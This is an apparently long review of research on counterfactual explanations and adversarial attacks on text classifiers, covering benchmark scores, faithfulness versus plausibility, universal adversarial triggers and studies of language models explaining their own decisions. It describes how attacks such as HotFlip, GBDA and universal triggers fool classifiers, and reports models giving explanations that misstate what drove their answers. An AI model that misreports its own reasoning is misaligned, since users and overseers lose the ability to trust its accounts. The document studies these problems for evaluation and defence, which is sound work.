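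To measure text quality, Nguyen and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to rate each text's grammar, cohesiveness and fluency, and averaged the three ratings. GPT-3.5 rated LLAMA-2's edits higher than human edits on both datasets, which Nguyen and colleagues suggest may be a bias of language models. GBDA's text is in lower case with stray spaces around the punctuation, which could have lowered its score regardless of its wording.

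Cohesiveness is an awkward measure for SNLI. Nguyen and colleagues had a second language model, Mistral, rate the sentence pairs. The crowd workers' pairs averaged 4.08 for cohesiveness when the second sentence followed from the first, and 3.06 when it contradicted the first. They treat this as confirmation that the ratings make sense, but it also means that an edit meant to create a contradiction will score lower even if it is well written.

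Of the three groups, only Robeer and colleagues used human judges. They showed 196 native English speakers pairs of edited texts and asked which was more natural. On SST-2, people preferred CounterfactualGAN's text to PWWS+'s by 58% to 35%, to word deletion's by 66% to 32%, and to TextFooler's by 71% to 16%. These results suggest that PWWS+, an adapted attack, produces text at least as natural as that of word deletion, one of the oldest explanation methods. That is a low bar, because word deletion often leaves fragments.

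### From first place to last

Picking a single winner requires deciding which scores to count. The table below ranks the four programs on SNLI from 1 (best) to 4 on each of Nguyen and colleagues' scores, then averages the ranks.

| Scores counted | GBDA | MiCE | CREST | LLAMA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate, probability change, perplexity, distance | 1.75 | 2.75 | 2.63 | 2.88 |
| The same four, plus average text quality | 2.20 | 2.60 | 2.70 | 2.50 |
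| The same four, plus grammar, cohesiveness and fluency separately | 2.71 | 2.43 | 2.79 | 2.07 |
| Average text quality only | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The attack comes first in the top row and last in the bottom row. When text quality counts as three scores instead of one, the attack falls from first to third and LLAMA-2 rises to first, although LLAMA-2 changed only 39% of the labels. Nguyen and colleagues do not combine their scores in this way and conclude that no single method is best.

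Overlapping scores make the problem worse. Flip rate and probability change both measure movement toward the target label, so a benchmark that counts them separately gives that quality double weight. In the IMDB results, diversity (how much two edits of the same text differ) correlated at 0.93 with distance from the original text. A benchmark that rewards both diversity and small edits therefore largely rewards opposite things.

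### What people thought of the edits

Dobiczek and colleagues made the most direct comparison between automatic scores and human opinion of edited text. They edited statements from the Federal Reserve's committee, which are much harder to edit convincingly than film reviews. None of their three generators is an attack, but most of their scores are also used to evaluate attacks. They collected 1,500 fluency ratings from members of the public for edits of 100 sentences. They also asked central bank employees to rate the edits of five of those sentences for fluency and plausibility.

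| | Perplexity | Share of text edited | Fluency, public | Fluency, experts | Plausibility, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 37 | 0.69 | 2.86 | 2.26 | 1.83 |
| Polyjuice | 91 | 0.31 | 3.40 | 3.45 | 2.45 |
| RELITC | 101 | 0.14 | 3.43 | 3.90 | 2.12 |

No generator reached 3, or "sufficient", for plausibility on the 1-to-5 scale used for human ratings. RELITC produced the most fluent text but misused technical terms. In one statement, it changed a phrase about the expansion in economic activity to "the impact of the response is still robust". One expert said the vagueness made it hard to tell what message the committee was trying to send.

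None of the automatic scores correlated strongly with plausibility. The largest correlation was 0.32, for perplexity, and it had the wrong sign, since experts tended to rate the more surprising texts as slightly more plausible. But the study had only 15 edited texts (five sentences and three generators). With so few, a correlation has to exceed about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

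Edit distance predicted fluency, with a correlation of −0.56 for the experts and −0.21 for the public. The reason may be partly trivial, because when a generator changes only a seventh of a sentence, the rest is still the Federal Reserve's original text, which was already fluent.

A larger study found a similar mismatch for explanations of decisions about tables of data. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Participants judged, among other things, whether each explanation was understandable, plausible and satisfying. Seven automatic scores mostly correlated weakly with the ratings, and the correlations varied between datasets. Combining more of the scores did not reliably improve predictions of the ratings. The study could reliably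 detect only correlations of 0.5 or more, but Liedeker and colleagues argue that a useful substitute for human judgement should reach that level.

Language models may not be a good substitute either. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) compared three language-model judges' ratings of counterfactual explanations with human ratings and found weak or negative correlations for all three. These judges are much newer than GPT-3.5, which produced the table's text-quality ratings for GBDA and MiCE, so those ratings call for some caution, although GBDA's text is plainly poor in the published examples.

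### Newer models, older scores

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated these comparisons with attacks included and a large language model as the classifier. Some research has moved to a different set-up, in which a language model labels a text and then writes a counterfactual for its own decision. Researchers test the counterfactual by giving it to the same model in a new conversation, so that its earlier answer doesn't influence the new one, as *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) explains.

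The scores have changed less than the models. *iFlip* still reports flip rate, similarity and perplexity under GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Any weakness in those scores therefore still applies, but the results for particular attacks may not. HotFlip and GBDA need a classifier's gradients, which companies that sell access to a language model generally do not provide. A new comparison on such models would have to use other attacks, which might produce much better text.

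### A wrong ranking and a wrong impression

Letting attacks into a benchmark seems to create two risks, either of which can occur without the other. The benchmark can mislead a developer about which method to use, and an edited text can mislead the person who reads it.

Suppose a developer picks GBDA because it has the best average rank on the first four SNLI scores. This is a sensible choice for finding her classifier's weak points, but the ranking is misleading if she wants to explain decisions to customers, even if she notices the garbled text before any customer sees it. Removing GBDA from the table wouldn't make the scores better at identifying good explanations. Polyjuice would still rank first on SST-2 by perplexity, although it fails to change the label about two times in three.

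Suppose the author of the IMDB review asks why the site labelled it negative, and the site sends her GBDA's version. She sees that "terrible" and "trash" are gone and that 17 has become 30, so she could reasonably conclude that the number counted against the film. The label did change, so the edit counts as a success under flip rate, and GBDA's rank has no effect on what she believes. An explanation method can create the same kind of false impression if it makes an unnecessary change, and fluent text may make that impression harder to correct.

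An edit can also be accurate but teach the reader very little. For the sentence "the movie has lots of dancing and fabulous music", one of CounterfactualGAN's candidates only replaces "lots" with "loads". If that changed BERT's answer to negative, the edit would be accurate, but few readers could use it to predict BERT's answer on another review. PWWS+, the adapted attack, replaced "has" with "lack" and removed the mention of dancing. The result is less grammatical, but a reader can at least see why a film that lacks fabulous music might get a negative label.

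*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests explanations by this ability to predict the model, and notes that flip rate and textual similarity don't measure it. A critic who has seen the "her" edit might predict that "I adored her in this film" will also count as negative, and she might well be right. Seeing 17 become 30 would give her no similar basis for predicting how the model will classify her next review. Robeer and colleagues asked their participants only which text was more natural, and the two experiments from 2024 had no human raters.

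## Should an explanation be true to the model or make sense to the reader?

Suppose that changing only the 17 to 30 had flipped the label of that IMDB review. No reader would think better of the film, but the classifier's answer would depend on the number. A benchmark that rejected the edit as meaningless would reject a true statement about the classifier. It would also favour a method that ignored the number and returned a more sensible edit, such as changing "terrible" to "wonderful". A person reviewing the classifier would then think too highly of it.

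The hardest objection to keeping attacks out of explanation benchmarks concerns faithfulness, which is how far an explanation reflects what the model relies on, as opposed to what people find convincing. But an edit can also read well and reveal almost nothing about the model, and language models now produce such edits easily.

### Patterns that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples arise because classifiers learn patterns that predict the right label but that people don't notice or use. Training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favor ears and tails over a faint texture that predicts the label equally well. Many researchers have instead treated adversarial examples as quirks of training or of high-dimensional data.

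They define a feature g as any function that turns an input x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The true label y is either +1 or −1.

- g is *useful* if E[y · g(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ above zero. On average, the feature then points towards the true label.
- g is *robustly useful* if E[min over δ of y · g(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ above zero, where δ ranges over the changes an attacker may make. The feature then still points the right way after the worst allowed change.

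A feature that passes the first test and fails the second is useful but non-robust. Suppose half the reviews on a film site are positive, and every review contains either "him" or "her". "Him" appears in 60% of the positive reviews and 40% of the negative ones. If g is +1 for "him" and −1 for "her", then y · g is +1 for 60% of reviews and −1 for the rest, so its average is 0.2. A classifier that looked only at the pronoun would be right 60% of the time. But an attacker who is allowed to swap pronouns can make y · g equal −1 for every review, so the feature isn't robust. A classifier trained for accuracy will still use the pronoun if it adds information to the other words.

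To show that such features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looked mislabelled. They picked a new label for each photograph, altered it very slightly until an ordinary classifier gave it that label, and stored the altered photograph under the new label. A person would see, for example, a dog labelled "cat". The researchers then trained a new classifier on these photographs and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones.

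On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the fresh classifier got 63.3% right when the new labels were random, compared with 95.3% after normal training and about 10% for guessing. In a harder version, every class received the label of another class, so the visible content consistently matched a wrong label. The classifier still got 43.7% right. The tiny alterations must therefore have carried information that also applies to real photographs.

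Ilyas and colleagues argue that if a model relies on non-robust features, a method that requires explanations to look sensible will hide some of what the model uses. They write that while this reliance lasts, nobody can expect explanations that are "both human-meaningful and faithful to the models themselves". On this view, a benchmark's plausibility filter may remove noise but also evidence of what the model uses.

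Researchers dispute how far the argument extends. Ilyas and colleagues tested only images and accept that some adversarial examples have other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of model weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in the way that natural ones are, because if they were, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

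The faithfulness objection mostly still holds. If an edit exploits a bug, the model's answer still depends on the edit, and a developer would want to know that. Whether the cause is a bug or a pattern in the data matters more for the repair, because retraining may remove a bug in one set of weights but will probably reproduce a pattern learned from the data.

The pessimism about explanations applies less to text. The patterns in the photographs were too faint for people to see, but anyone can read the word "her". Browne and Swift argued that a changed word usually means something to people, while a changed pixel does not. So an explanation of a text model can often be both faithful to a non-robust feature and understandable.

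### Words that work on any text

Attacks have taught researchers about text models. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for short sequences of words that push a model towards a chosen answer when added to any input. Their search adapts HotFlip by averaging the gradients over a batch of texts, so it finds words that work on many of them. Three added words with no obvious sentiment cut a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86% to 29%. On SNLI pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, a single added word cut accuracy from about 90% to below 1%.

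To find out why the triggers worked, Wallace and colleagues then ranked the words in SNLI by how strongly each was associated with each label. The triggers came near the top. When the researchers skipped the search and added words that ranked highly for "contradiction", accuracy on the same kind of pair fell to between 1% and 4%. The classifiers had learned to treat certain words as signs of a contradiction, regardless of the other sentence.

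Some of the SNLI triggers are negations, so a reader might agree that the altered pair is contradictory, in which case the classifier would not clearly be wrong. But an unrelated sports noun was about as effective, which no change of meaning can explain.

Wallace and colleagues also studied models that answer questions by picking out a phrase from a paragraph. The triggers for these models contained a planted answer. When they cut each question down to its question word, such as "where", a baseline model chose the planted answer in 96% to 100% of cases. The model seems to have selected a phrase of the right type, such as a place, near words that often surround an answer. Word associations alone did not explain these triggers, and the analysis does not cover the three sentiment words, which remain puzzling.

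This is good evidence that meaningless edits can reveal real faults, but getting it took much more work, including the rankings and the shortened questions. Someone who saw only one altered pair and its new label would have learned little more than that the classifier was fragile.

### What one flip shows

An invented classifier illustrates the limits of a single edit. Its score starts at −0.5, and it adds 1.5 for "loved", adds 0.2 for "him" and subtracts 1.5 for "her". It ignores all other words and labels a text "positive" if the total is above zero.

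| Text | Total | Label |
|---|---|---|
| I loved him in this film | 1.2 | positive |
| I loved **her** in this film | −0.5 | negative |
| I loved in this film ("him" deleted) | 1.0 | positive |
| I him in this film ("loved" deleted) | −0.3 | negative |

Replacing "him" with "her" changes the model's answer for this text, but that does not show why the original review was labeled positive. "Loved" contributed most to that label, as the deletion shows. "Him" contributed only 0.2, and the label stays positive without it, though a reader who saw only the "her" edit might conclude that "him" was the reason.

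The edit also doesn't show how the model would label other texts. If "adored" were worth 2.5, then "I adored her in this film" would total 0.5 and count as positive despite the bias. An edit that adds words, as a trigger does, explains the original label even less well, because words that weren't in the original text cannot be the reason for its label.

The faithfulness objection therefore shows that a benchmark should not discard an edit merely for being strange, but not that every edit that flips the label is a good explanation of the decision.

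Defenders of plausibility also reply that a model's behaviour on broken text is weak evidence of its behaviour on normal text. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) make this case against LIME, a popular explanation method, in *LIME-LLM*. LIME deletes random words, records how the classifier scores each damaged version, and fits a weighted sum to the scores, with the weights serving as the explanation. A classifier trained on natural sentences may respond erratically to fragments such as "movie bad", so the weights may be wrong. Mihaila and colleagues instead have a language model fill the gaps with fluent text.

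The reply is reasonable for estimating how much each word matters in ordinary use. It is less convincing for "her", which makes a normal sentence, or for a company that expects people to send its classifier garbled text on purpose.

Their evaluation shows how a benchmark can reward a method for hiding a classifier's fault. They asked people to mark the words that justified each label, and scored each method by how well its weights picked out those words. On film reviews, their method scored 0.681, where 0.5 is chance. A rival with access to the classifier's internals scored 0.665, though with 50 reviews the difference could easily be luck. They describe such results as better fidelity. But few people would mark "him" as the reason a review is positive, so if a classifier relied on that word, a method that correctly reported this would score lower than one that pointed to "loved". They also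 tested only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, which excludes the cases where a bias caused a mistake.

### A good edit from a generator that never saw the classifier

Dobiczek and colleagues built a simple generator that illustrates the opposite danger. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, a sentence from the Federal Reserve's committee, along with sample sentences with the original label and others with the target label. They asked for a sentence that should get the target label, with at most five changes. GPT-4o wrote five versions of each of 25 sentences, without any information from the classifier about what it relied on.

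| | GPT-4o | RELITC | PPLM | Polyjuice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate (higher is better) | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| "Faithfulness" score (higher) | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Share of text edited (lower) | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.26 |

GPT-4o had the highest success rate, although it beat RELITC by only two sentences out of 25. Dobiczek and colleagues also thought its sentences were the best written. More surprisingly, GPT-4o came first on a score meant to measure faithfulness. They attribute this to the score, which depends heavily on whether the label changes.

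In one case, GPT-4o changed a statement that inflation was fairly low and might edge down further into a neutral version, in which inflation was "running at a stable rate and might fluctuate somewhat". The new wording is sensible, but it reflects GPT-4o's idea of neutral language rather than the classifier's. Dobiczek and colleagues conclude that such a generator could help create datasets but is unlikely to explain a classifier, and that it may introduce its own biases.

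The same point applies to the film review. One classifier might ignore pronouns while another penalises "her". A generator without access to either will probably produce "I hated him in this film" for both. The edit flips the label both times, so it is true of each classifier, but nobody could use it to tell them apart. A person learns little about the classifier, and only by checking the label afterwards.

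A high flip rate is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness. It shows that the model changes its answer somewhere between two texts, but any competent classifier would do that if the second text completely reversed the first.

### Asking a model about itself

Two studies found that a language model's explanations of its own decisions are often unreliable, even though the same model makes the decisions and writes the explanations.

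In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues tested seven language models, including GPT-4.1, o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Llama 3.3. The models judged whether a person earned over $50,000, whether a house cost over $1.5 million, and whether a patient had heart disease. Each case was described in words but had only two to four features, each with a limited range of values. The researchers could therefore get a prediction for every possible case (1,600 to 1,936 per task) and find the nearest one that changed the answer. Ordinary text can be edited in too many ways for such an exhaustive search.

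They scored each explanation by its excess distance, which is how much further it moved than the nearest successful change. Distance is the average change across features, with each change measured as a share of that feature's range. For example, suppose a house has three bedrooms, two bathrooms, two floors and 2,500 square feet, and doubling the area would be enough to change the model's answer. Area ranges from 500 to 10,000, so that change has a distance of (2,500 / 9,500) / 4, or about 0.07. If the model instead proposes the largest house possible, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet, the distance is about 0.66 and the excess is about 0.59.

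When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, it proposed the largest possible house in 46% of cases. With no instruction to keep changes small, its explanations changed its own answer every time on all three tasks. However, their average excess distance was 0.16 for income, 0.42 for houses and 0.50 for heart disease. Across all models and tasks, only 2.9% of explanations were the nearest possible change.

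Asking for the smallest change produced the opposite failure. On the income task, the share of explanations that changed the model's answer fell from 97% to 36% on average. Those that did change it were close to the smallest change that would work, but the rest were false. A patient might hear that a slightly lower blood pressure would have changed the prediction, when it would not have.

Mayne and colleagues ruled out some simple causes of the failed explanations. The models that reason at length before answering compared distances correctly 98% to 100% of the time. When the question was reworded 50 times, 91% of the failed explanations still failed, so an unstable decision boundary does not explain most of the failures. But when the researchers read 30 of one model's reasoning traces, they found no attempt to predict its own answers. It wrote as if some other model had made the decision.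 Telling it to predict itself raised its success rate on the house task only from 21% to 23%.

The other study, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, used real text. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues had ten LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 models, ranging from about 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters, label film reviews and SNLI sentence pairs. Each model then edited the text to change its own answer and labelled the result. The correlation between model size and flip rate, the share of edits that changed the answer, was 0.87, and each doubling in size went with a rise of 12 percentage points. Six doublings, from 1 billion to 64 billion parameters, would add 72 points, so the trend has to level off soon after because the rate can't exceed 100%.

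Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its performance, but the two results are compatible. Their smallest model had 27 billion parameters, and even the weaker models could change their own answers when the edit could be any size. The models had difficulty doing so with a small edit. Kalyvas and colleagues report that edits stayed close to the original, but they could not measure how much smaller a successful edit might have been. Neither study included a model released in 2026, so current models may do better.

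Kalyvas and colleagues also measured what share of each model's changes fell on words people had marked as evidence for the label. If people had marked "loved" in the film review, changing it to "hated" would score 1, while changing "him" to "her" would score 0, however much the model relied on the pronoun. This score rose with model size too (a correlation of 0.78), which may mean that larger models base their decisions on the words people would use.

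But prompting alone could raise the score. When Kalyvas and colleagues told a model to identify the key evidence before editing it, the edits became smaller and overlapped more with the words people had marked, but they changed the model's answer less often. These better-looking explanations were less true to the model, and the researchers suggest that they reflected the prompt more than the model's decision. A benchmark that scored methods by agreement with people would have ranked them higher.

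### Training the model to have sensible explanations

If a model relies on meaningless patterns, an explanation method can reveal or hide them. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues propose changing the model instead. They argue that the plausibility of explanations should depend on the model rather than the explanation method. A method restricted to realistic counterfactuals can find a plausible one even for a model that is easy to fool, making the model look better than it is. A faithful method should return plausible counterfactuals only when the model has learned what plausible examples look like. Ilyas and colleagues similarly concluded that models will be both robust and interpretable only if people build human preferences into training.

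Counterfactual training works roughly as follows. During training, the program takes some examples, picks a different target label for each, and follows the model's gradients until the model assigns that label. It then compares each resulting counterfactual, x′, with a real example of the target label, x⁺. If M is the model's score for the target label, one of the terms that training tries to reduce is

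M(x′) − M(x⁺)

Suppose the model gives a counterfactual a score of 5 and a real example a score of 2. The difference, 3, is one term in the training objective, and training pushes the first score down and the second up. This makes unrealistic inputs a poor way to get the label, so later searches have to end closer to real examples. Another term trains the model to resist small adversarial changes, using half-finished counterfactuals from the same search. The remaining terms encourage correct answers and keep the scores from growing too large.

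Altmeyer and colleagues tested this on nine datasets, none of them text. Four were artificial patterns of points, four were tables about people or housing, and one was images of handwritten digits. They measured the distance from the counterfactuals to real examples of the target label, which was 16% lower on average than for a conventionally trained network. The largest drop, 59%, was on an artificial dataset. The distance fell by about 10% on three of the four tables and by 6% on the digits, and did not change significantly on the fourth table or on one artificial dataset.

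The new networks were also much harder to fool than conventional ones. On some datasets, large enough adversarial changes cut the conventional network's accuracy to almost nothing, while the new network's held up well. Accuracy on unaltered data stayed about the same, except on one set of credit records, where it fell substantially. Altmeyer and colleagues do not claim to beat methods designed only for robustness.

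As a side effect of the training, the share of searches that reached the target label fell from 99% to 68% on census data and from 100% to 72% on credit-card data. Altmeyer and colleagues expected a drop like this, because the training removes easy, implausible ways of changing the label. A benchmark that used flip rate alone would count the drop as a failure of the explanation method, when the model may simply have become harder to attack.

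They also compared three ways of finding the counterfactuals used in training. The one they designed to reflect what the model had learned worked best. Another, which relied on a separate generative model for realism, tended to bring smaller gains and sometimes made the explanations less plausible. This supports their position, since realism from an outside source gave the model less to learn from.

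The approach searches through continuous values, so applying it to text would require a search method like those that attacks on text already use. It also helps only people who can retrain the model. If a critic asks why a classifier rejected her review last week, the explanation has to describe last week's classifier, including any strange patterns it relied on.

### Who needs which property

Dobiczek and colleagues recommend balancing faithfulness and plausibility. That seems right for some users, but others need only one of the two.

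A developer looking for faults needs edits that are true to the model, even if they are implausible. If an odd noun or a changed number flips the label, she wants to see it, and she can run further tests to find out why. Rejecting such edits would make her job harder. An auditor checking for bias has much the same needs, but must also be able to say what the model is responding to. The auditor could report that changing "her" flips the label, but could not make a useful finding out of three baffling words.

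The actress whose reviews count as negative needs an explanation that is both true to the classifier and understandable, because she can't base a complaint on an edit that misrepresents the classifier or use one she doesn't understand. A manager deciding whether to approve the classifier also needs both, and should be especially wary of fluent, sensible edits, because a generator with no access to the classifier could have written them.

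Some people only want a good text with a different label. Someone drafting a central bank statement may want a version that the classifier and the markets will treat as neutral, and a researcher may want more training examples. Both need plausible text whose true label has changed, and the drafter also needs to check that the classifier assigns the new label. The GPT-4o generator would suit them well, because neither needs to know why the classifier made its decision.

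## How an evaluation can keep the two purposes apart

An evaluation can serve both a developer who wants to cause errors in a classifier and a critic who wants to understand it, if it records enough about each edit to show which of them the edit would help. Published studies cover most of the necessary steps, but none appears to combine them for edited text. In the procedure below, "inference" marks anything that goes beyond what the named study did or recommended.

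1. State who will use the results and what they want to find out. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, argues that an explanation's usefulness depends heavily on who receives it and what they are trying to do.
2. Ask people to label every text before and after editing, without showing them the model's answers. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang and colleagues collected such labels for edited texts, and they distinguish edits meant to change a model's prediction from edits meant to change the true label. Collecting them for the originals too, and for attacks and explanation methods alike, is inference.
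3. Record whether the model labelled the original correctly. An attack needs a right answer to spoil, so only correctly labelled originals should count towards attack success (inference).
4. Report attack success and explanatory value as two results. Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, argue for a similar separation in medicine. They hold that finding a change that would make another answer right is a different ability from explaining the present answer, and that the two should not share a score. Extending this to attacks is inference.
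5. Find out whether readers notice the edit and can say what changed. Robeer and colleagues argued that an explanation requires this, but they estimated it with a language model. Asking readers directly is inference.
6. Test whether the edit helps readers predict the model's labels for new texts. Several studies from 2026 run such tests on explanations written in ordinary prose. Using them on edited texts is inference.

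Recording whether the model's first answer was right can reveal an effect that an average over all questions mostly hides. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, language models predicted how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question. Their predictions tended to repeat GPT-4's first answer. When other language models had written the follow-up questions, seeing GPT-4's explanation reduced this tendency by less than 10 percentage points overall, but by 20 to 30 points where the first answer had been wrong.

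### One hundred reviews and two methods

In this invented example, a classifier correctly labels 100 film reviews as positive or negative. Method A and Method B each edit all 100, and readers then label the edited versions.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's label changes (flip rate) | 95 | 80 |
| Model's label changes, readers' label does not (attack success) | 80 | 10 |
| Both labels change (matched flips) | 15 | 70 |
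| Model's label stays the same | 5 | 20 |

Let f(x) be the model's label for a text x, y(x) the readers' label, and x′ the edited text. An attack succeeds when f(x′) ≠ f(x) and y(x′) = y(x). A flip is matched when f(x′) ≠ f(x) and y(x′) = f(x′). With two labels, the rates of successful attacks and matched flips add up to the flip rate. With three, as in SNLI, readers may choose a label that is neither the old one nor the model's new one. They may also find a text too garbled to label. Each of these two outcomes needs its own row in the results table.

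Method A has the higher flip rate and finds eight times as many of the classifier's errors as Method B, but B has far more matched flips. The strictest published rule for what counts as a counterfactual would keep only the matched flips, which is one argument for using them as the explanation score.

But B's 70 matched flips might mostly replace "loved" with "hated" or make similar changes. They would show that the classifier treats hostile verbs as hostile, which most readers would have guessed. Six of the ten unmatched flips might replace "him" with "her", which would show a bias that few readers would have guessed. A fair classifier would have produced the same 70 matched flips but not the six pronoun flips, so a reader would learn much more from those six about whether this classifier is fair.

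If matched flips were the only score, B's makers could raise it from 70 to 76 by programming B to skip pronouns and change the verb instead, so the benchmark would reward them for hiding the bias.

Unmatched flips are not always informative, though, since all 80 of A's could be swaps like "cherished" for "loved". Comparing the two labels shows how an edit affects the model and the meaning, but only a test with readers can show what they learn from it.

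Labels for the texts that did not flip are also useful. If one of B's 20 failures turned a favourable review into a hostile one and the classifier still predicted "positive", B has revealed an error that neither flip rate nor attack success would record.

Some of B's ten unmatched flips might also be readers' mistakes. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, people gave the wrong label to about 11% of unedited reviews, and 11% of 80 is about nine. If each label comes from one reader, nearly all ten of these apparent attacks could be mistakes. Taking the majority label of three readers would lower the error rate to about 3.5%, or roughly three texts in 80, if readers err independently. They often won't, because they will find the same reviews ambiguous.

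### Who supplies the true labels

Human labels are affordable for a small study but expensive for a large one. Wang and colleagues' 90 participants each labelled 15 short texts in 45 minutes on average, or three minutes per text. At that rate, having three readers label each of the 300 texts in the invented example (100 originals and 200 edits) would take 45 hours and cost $675 at an assumed $15 an hour. The film-review half of the benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues has 2,440 texts, counting 488 originals and one edit of each by four programs. Labelling each text three times would take about 366 hours and cost about $5,500, and probably more, because those reviews are much longer.

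The bill also recurs. Researchers can reuse labels for the originals, but every new method produces new edits that nobody has labelled.

Using a language model as the judge costs much less, but the errors are large. Wang and colleagues compared 15 judge models with their human participants. Even the best judge's count of changed labels differed from the human count by about 23 percentage points on average. On SNLI, every judge found fewer changed labels than people did, while on SST-2's film-review sentences most judges found more, so a fixed correction would not work across datasets. In the invented example, an overcount of 23 would be enough to hide all ten of B's unmatched flips.

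High accuracy on ordinary texts did not make a model a good judge. The models whose judgements were closest to people's came from a different family than the one that wrote the edits, and had no extra training on the dataset. Purkayastha and colleagues' judges lacked this independence. GPT-4o mini, one of the six models they tested, also made 837 of the 900 judgements about whether a proposed change was plausible. MedGemma 27B, which performed best, made the other 63. No clinician checked any of the judgements, so the researchers describe their results as screening.

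A reasonable compromise is to have a model judge every edit and have people label a random sample from each method (inference). With 100 human labels, the estimate of the judge's error rate would be accurate to within about 10 percentage points. That is precise enough to tell A from B but not to count B's pronoun swaps, so people should also check every flip that the judge calls unmatched.

### What readers notice

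Whether readers notice an edit depends on whether they also see the original, so an evaluation could test both conditions (inference). Readers who see only the edited text would say whether anything looks wrong. Readers who see both versions would point to the change and say in their own words what it suggests about the model. If software highlights the changed words, everyone will notice them, so only the readers' account of what the change suggests is informative.

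The way explanations are presented can distort survey answers. Stefanowski describes a master's thesis survey that compared three ways of explaining image classifiers. In the pilot, the different visual styles of the results confused people, so the student redrew them all in one style before collecting 148 responses. A survey on text should also present all outputs in one style, starting by fixing the odd spacing and missing capitals in GBDA's output.

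### Can readers predict the model?

A prediction test measures whether an explanation has taught someone how a model behaves. The largest recent example is by Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, who tested 18 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question, such as whether a described patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. A second model, the predictor, then guessed what the first would say about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the normalised simulatability gain:

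NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%, which is the share of errors the explanations removed. A gain of 0 means they didn't help, and a negative gain means they misled the predictor.

The choice of new cases matters as much as the formula. Mayne and colleagues used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven real datasets, and allowed each new case to differ from the original in at most two features. They argue that invented changes can produce medically implausible patients, and that a case very different from the original tests the predictor's general knowledge more than what it learned from the explanation.

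Explanations helped the predictors for all 18 models, with an NSG of 11% to 37%. The unnormalised gains were 4 to 11 percentage points. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

In one of those failures, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue straight, and explained that it avoids intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it steered the car into the men. The edit revealed that the choice depended on sex, which the explanation had left out, much as changing "him" to "her" reveals a dependence in the film review.

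A high score does not prove that an explanation describes the particular model. Mayne and colleagues also gave predictors explanations from a different model that had given the same answer. These achieved 88% to 95% of the NSG of the model's own explanations. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from information about the task, or about how models generally reason. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a similar result for questions about Wikipedia passages. Llama's step-by-step reasoning raised a judge's accuracy at predicting Llama by 24 points and at predicting other models by 18 points.

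A test of edited texts needs the same control (inference). One group of readers could see edits made for this classifier, and another could see edits made for a different classifier or by a generator, like the GPT-4o one, without access to the classifier. If both groups predict this classifier's decisions equally well, readers have learned about film reviews from the edits and not about the classifier.

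Hong and Roth also compared forms of explanation. Naming the most influential word changed the judge's accuracy by about a point at most, while quoting the most influential sentence raised it by 10 to 17 points. Having a language model rewrite the evidence more fluently added only about 2 points. The single-word result is discouraging for one-word edits, but it may not carry over to short reviews, where the sentiment may depend on the verb, whereas an answer in a Wikipedia passage usually depends on a whole sentence.

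### Predictors that already know the answer

Suppose a classifier labels 90% of film reviews correctly. A reader who ignores the explanation and just judges each review will predict the classifier's output correctly 90% of the time, so learning about the pronoun bias can help only on the remaining 10%. If half of the test reviews are ones the classifier gets wrong, the same reader scores 50%, and an explanation can help on the other half.

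Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, balanced their test sets in this way and recommend over-sampling a model's errors. They found that language models acting as readers mostly solved the task themselves. Given only the task and class names, these readers scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Always giving the correct label would have scored 0.5, so the readers must have shared at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes on those datasets. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions. The readers were fairly small models without step-by-step reasoning, and larger ones may make better use of the information they are given.

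An earlier remedy was to hide the class names behind labels such as "Class_1". Poché and colleagues showed that an explanation can then score well just by revealing what the labels mean. Their dummy explanation, which only named the predicted class, beat every real method for this reason. Edited texts would also leak the labels, because anyone who sees "loved" become "hated" as "Class_0" becomes "Class_1" can work out which class is negative (inference).

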